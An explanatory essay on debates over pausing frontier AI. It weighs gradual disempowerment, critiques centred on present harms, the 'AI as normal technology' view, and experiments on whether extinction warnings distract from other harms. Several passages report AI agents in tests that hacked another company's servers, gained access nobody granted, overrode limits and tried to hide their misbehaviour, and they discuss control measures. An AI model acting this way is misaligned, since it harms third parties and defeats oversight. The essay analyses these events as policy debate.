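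AI needs less autonomy to weaken human influence on culture. A chatbot that only replies when someone writes to it can still take the place of a friend or a newspaper.

Goals also play a part in this process, but they are the goals of companies and governments. Velland's firms use AI to pursue profit more effectively than their human employees could. Limits on autonomous agents, like those that Aguirre and Margaret Mitchell's group have proposed, would slow this down by keeping people involved in the work. Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI autonomy among their suggestions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

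### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these accounts slide towards disaster without a serious fight, whereas people have usually responded to new technology by organising, and their opponents have organised against them. He adds that people respond to expectations as well as events, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

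Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public who might stop them. They also expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective. A country that resisted successfully might still fall behind one that didn't.

These replies work better for the late stages than for the early ones. In 2026 most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and over a hundred US communities have passed moratoriums on data centres, although few people have lost a job to AI. Jedlička is right that an account of the future should include this resistance. But his objection is a poor argument against a pause, because campaigning for a pause is one way people resist. If people stopped campaigning because they were assured that societies always resist,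 that assurance would be false.

Aligned AI might help them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated business. A loyal adviser could tell a Velland teacher early on where her country was heading. It might also tell her, correctly, that buying shares in an AI firm was the best thing she could do for her family. But advising her well wouldn't get thousands of people to act together, and the firms could afford more and better advisers than she could. Aligned AI would be most useful for negotiating agreements between large groups, and it would have to arrive while those groups still had something to bargain with.

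### When would a pause have to come?

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. According to Jedlička, the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario include manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption.

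Like the accumulative kind, gradual disempowerment has no single decisive moment, but it doesn't require anything to collapse. Velland's government could keep running efficiently for decades while its citizens mattered less and less. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people would suffer as the harms built up, which would give them more warning and more reason to act.

Someone who fears a decisive catastrophe has a clear reason to pause development before it happens. But governments can reduce accumulative risks without halting training, by dealing with the harms one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* expects much of this work to consist of managing how society uses AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

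The best argument for an early pause on these grounds is that people lose bargaining power as the process goes on. Workers today could still bring most economies to a standstill by striking, so they could demand shares in AI companies or constitutional protection for their income and expect a response. In Velland, workers have waited too long to do this. Unemployment is different because a government that is still willing to help can do so after people have lost their jobs.

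It is much harder to say when such a pause should end. Engineers might one day show that a model reliably accepts shutdown, but nobody knows how to show that a state will keep serving people it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they don't describe what success would look like. A pause that had to last until someone produced such a plan could easily become permanent.

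## Does the focus on autonomous AI neglect present harms?

Some researchers object that warnings about runaway machines draw attention away from the harm AI companies are already doing to real people with systems that have no goals of their own. If they are right, a pause aimed at preventing loss of control might not help the people being harmed today.

### The researchers whose work the letter cited

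The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on the paper, was unhappy with the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter took questionable ideas for granted, and called "ignoring active harms right now" a privilege that some people don't have.

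Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a colleague (2023) replied to the letter calling for a pause on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, for the letter's focus on "powerful digital minds". They named three harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers and taking of other people's data on a huge scale by companies, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces old prejudices, and the concentration of power in the hands of a few people.

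They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, immigrants who face automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering model output. They rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run". A pause changes the speed of development, but they wanted to change what companies build and whom it serves.

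Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is overstated. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked first about propaganda, objected to leaving decisions to unelected technology leaders, and called for legal liability for harm caused by AI. It did leave out exploited workers, appropriated data and discrimination.

### The wrong version of each risk

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to the letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter described a speculative version of each.

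| Risk | The letter's version, as they read it | The version they thought was already harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Propagandists flood the internet with machine-written lies | People trust careless output; the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles that it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | AI takes every job | Companies use artists' work without paying, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour |
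| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace people | Attackers hijack AI assistants to steal data, shut down systems or spread computer worms |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that propagandists had always struggled to spread lies, not to write them, and that a pause on new models would not address the harm existing models do. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts as a way to help artists. For most other harms they preferred product safety and consumer protection law, because a search engine and a medical app go wrong in different ways.

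Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software, and no longer from making models bigger. This was half right, since connecting a model to email and a browser turned Lena's adviser into an agent. But connections alone don't explain the attack on Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years, and that what had changed was how capable the models were.

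Both replies combine three complaints, any of which could be true without the others: that talk of digital minds hides the companies responsible, that focusing on speculative dangers takes attention away from present ones, and that alarm makes AI look more impressive than it is.

### Who answers for a "rogue" agent?

Gebru and colleagues wrote that talk of digital minds "misattributes agency", and that accountability belongs with a system's builders. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan similarly argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a technology's greatest risks usually come from the people who control it.

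Since July 2026 this argument has centred on the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, though it takes the incidents seriously. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises reporters not to make machines sound more human than they are. Gebru, who is more worried about the law, warns in the headline of a Chinese interview, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), against letting companies use "loss of control" as an excuse to escape responsibility.

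She has a point about OpenAI. A reader told only that its agents "went rogue" would not learn about the company's own mistakes, such as running the tests without its monitoring software.

But a company can be fully responsible for a system that pursues goals. In many places, the owner of a dog that bites someone has to pay, even though nobody told the dog to bite. The owner also has good reason to find out why it bites. OpenAI is more responsible for the attack if it trained agents that override limits.

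Someone can also reject talk of digital minds and still worry about autonomy, as Mitchell did when she later argued against building fully autonomous agents.

This complaint is therefore a good reason for clear liability laws and careful language, but it doesn't refute the argument about control. Liability may do little against the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect damages after an irreversible loss of control.

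### Does alarm advertise AI?

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the abilities of the thing it criticises. They thought such criticism helped companies by making their products look otherworldly and by giving them a reason to keep their models secret.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute under the title *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a broader version of this complaint. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Gebru goes further and accuses the companies of acting deliberately. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) calls their warnings "a ploy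 for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research.

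This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still have the effects that *Nature*'s editors described. On 29 September 2026, after weeks in which AI executives had warned about their own products, several of them signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with President Trump, 澎湃新闻 reported. But the same alarm also helped produce a Senate hearing and a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years, which no company would have planned as marketing.

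### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

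"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's large economic effects will take decades. A new model changes little until companies have built products with it and reorganised their work around them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it.

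Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" confuses capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. When Lena gave her chatbot access to her accounts, its power grew but its capability stayed the same. People who fear superintelligence expect growing capability to bring power, and power to bring loss of control. They doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second, by making sure that a powerful system doesn't act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would focus on preventing the first step because they think people can limit how much power they give AI systems.

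Engineers already have ways to do this. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, monitor what it does, and make its actions reversible. Lena could have let her agent fill in the hotel's forms but pressed "send" herself.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero, although research might settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They also doubt the usual stories about machines that take orders too literally. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

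If AI is normal in this sense, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter more than machine takeover. These harms come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't oppose laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

The main objection, made in the forum post *AI is not normal technology*, is that AI may change the world gradually at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe only a medium-term future and say they don't know what comes after it. Someone who wants a pause because of what might happen after that period could accept nearly everything they say about the present.

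### Resilience or limits on development?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. If a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's staff, the request looks the same as an ordinary marketing request, so training the model to refuse would either block honest users or miss the fraudster. A good email filter can catch the message whichever model wrote it.

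They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce such limits more and more harshly. If only a few models remained, a flaw in one would affect everything built on it, much as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. Restrictions would also concentrate power, which makes one of the present harms worse.

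They admit that this creates a dilemma, because spreading AI widely would make a superintelligence harder to control if someone built one. They therefore prioritize measures that would help in either case, such as research on risks, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, was written before the July attack. It argues that a restriction needs an unusually strong justification if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A restriction that meets more than one of these conditions needs an even stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use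 it. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

These tests count more against a pause motivated by misuse than against one motivated by loss of control. A company whose model helps a terrorist hasn't committed the attack, but a company whose own agents break into another business is directly responsible. A pause passed by Congress would also follow normal procedures. The remaining objection is to acting before a catastrophe is demonstrated, and anyone who expects the first catastrophe to be irreversible will reject it.

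Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also hard to achieve in practice, because it requires many agencies to spend money and cooperate, which the US government is bad at. Restrictions on a few companies are simpler and more "morally satisfying". A country that rejects a pause in favour of resilience may therefore end up with neither.

### What the break-ins changed

Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views after the incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they look for a middle position between security specialists, who mostly blamed OpenAI's poor precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a failure of alignment. They agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they think controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment.

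They would put extra money into control before alignment. They want new methods for containing agents, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also say companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how AI companies run themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier".

They concede that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

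The first of these matters most for the pause debate. In 2025 they argued that risks come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, and that early tests would expose a reckless system before it could do much harm. In July the harm happened during a test, which makes it harder to argue that governments should regulate only how people use AI.

The attack also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. OpenAI never gave its agents access to the internet or to Hugging Face's servers, but the agents got both because they were good at hacking. So in computer security, a capable enough system can gain power that nobody gave it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they single out cyberattacks as something agents can carry out on their own.

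They think other parts of their view have held up, including the expectation that dangers will emerge gradually, with time to respond. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is encouraging, but people can react only to the misbehaviour they discover, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well a more capable agent could hide its misbehaviour.

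Other critics of the industry moved further. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) compares the reports of escaped agents, which by then included one from Meta, to cockroaches, because if you see one, there are probably more. He concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

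Narayanan said in 2023 that worries about machines replacing people were valid in the long term, but that people had repeatedly used these worries "to divert attention from present harms", Techdirt reported. Political scientists have since tested part of this claim.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 from the United States. The researchers assigned participants to see five headlines about AI's threat to human existence, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. They based the headlines on real ones, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of *The New York Times*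 so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the third experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each effect, how likely the effect was within ten years, and how serious it would be. If warnings about existential risk make people worry less about other harms, participants who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than those who saw no headlines.

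On the whole, warnings about existential risk from AI didn't distract people from its immediate harms. The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings of its capacity for immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

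The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read existential warnings rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

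The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording is better, because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

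The experiments also can't measure effects on funding or legislation. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both alignment and preventing wrongful arrests. Sarah Myers West made this version of the complaint in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that the letter's focus on long-term risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need". Testing her claim would require comparing budgets, bills and enforcement cases from before and after warnings about extinction became common.

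Individual cases suggest different answers. Senator Sanders wrote separate bills about data centres and superintelligence, so one concern did not stop him from pursuing the other. Researchers have less time to pursue both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future, because their essay on the subject had been so influential. Although they opposed the superintelligence view, debating it took up time they had once spent on present harms.

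Campaigners have a practical reason to keep addressing present harms. In tests of campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that public concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not led to lasting public action.

### Would a pause help the people AI harms now?

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list some present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*: wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. The pause proposed in 2023 would not have stopped police from using face-recognition software, which can lead them to arrest the wrong person. PauseAI's proposal would not stop them either, because it exempts narrow systems.

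Other remedies would help him and also reduce the risk of losing control.

| Remedy | For people AI harms now | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for what a company's systems do | The arrested man can claim damages | A company whose agents break into another business has to pay |
| Disclosure of training data and methods | Artists can find out whether a company used their work | Evaluators can spot training that rewards cheating |
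| Outside audits and incident reports | Auditors can find discrimination | Auditors can find agents that evade limits |
| Better pay and care for data workers | Helps them directly | Does little |
| A pause on training frontier models | Does little about products already in use | Gives researchers time to work on alignment |

The first three rows include much of what Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023. Someone who fears runaway agents has good reason to support all of it, and the Future of Life Institute had itself asked for liability and audits. There is more conflict over open models and competition, where a measure that spreads power could also spread dangerous capabilities.

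The critics are right that a pause on frontier training is a poor remedy for most present harms. But most campaigners don't offer a pause as a substitute for other laws, so this is not a strong objection to their position, and many signatories of the 2023 letter were also worried about present harms. Still, present harms don't make such a pause necessary, since governments could deal with nearly all of them while training continued.

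The complaint about who gets to decide is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for public support before superintelligence is developed, which gives ordinary people more influence than the 2023 letter did. But the public could approve a superintelligence while the workers who label its data were still badly paid.
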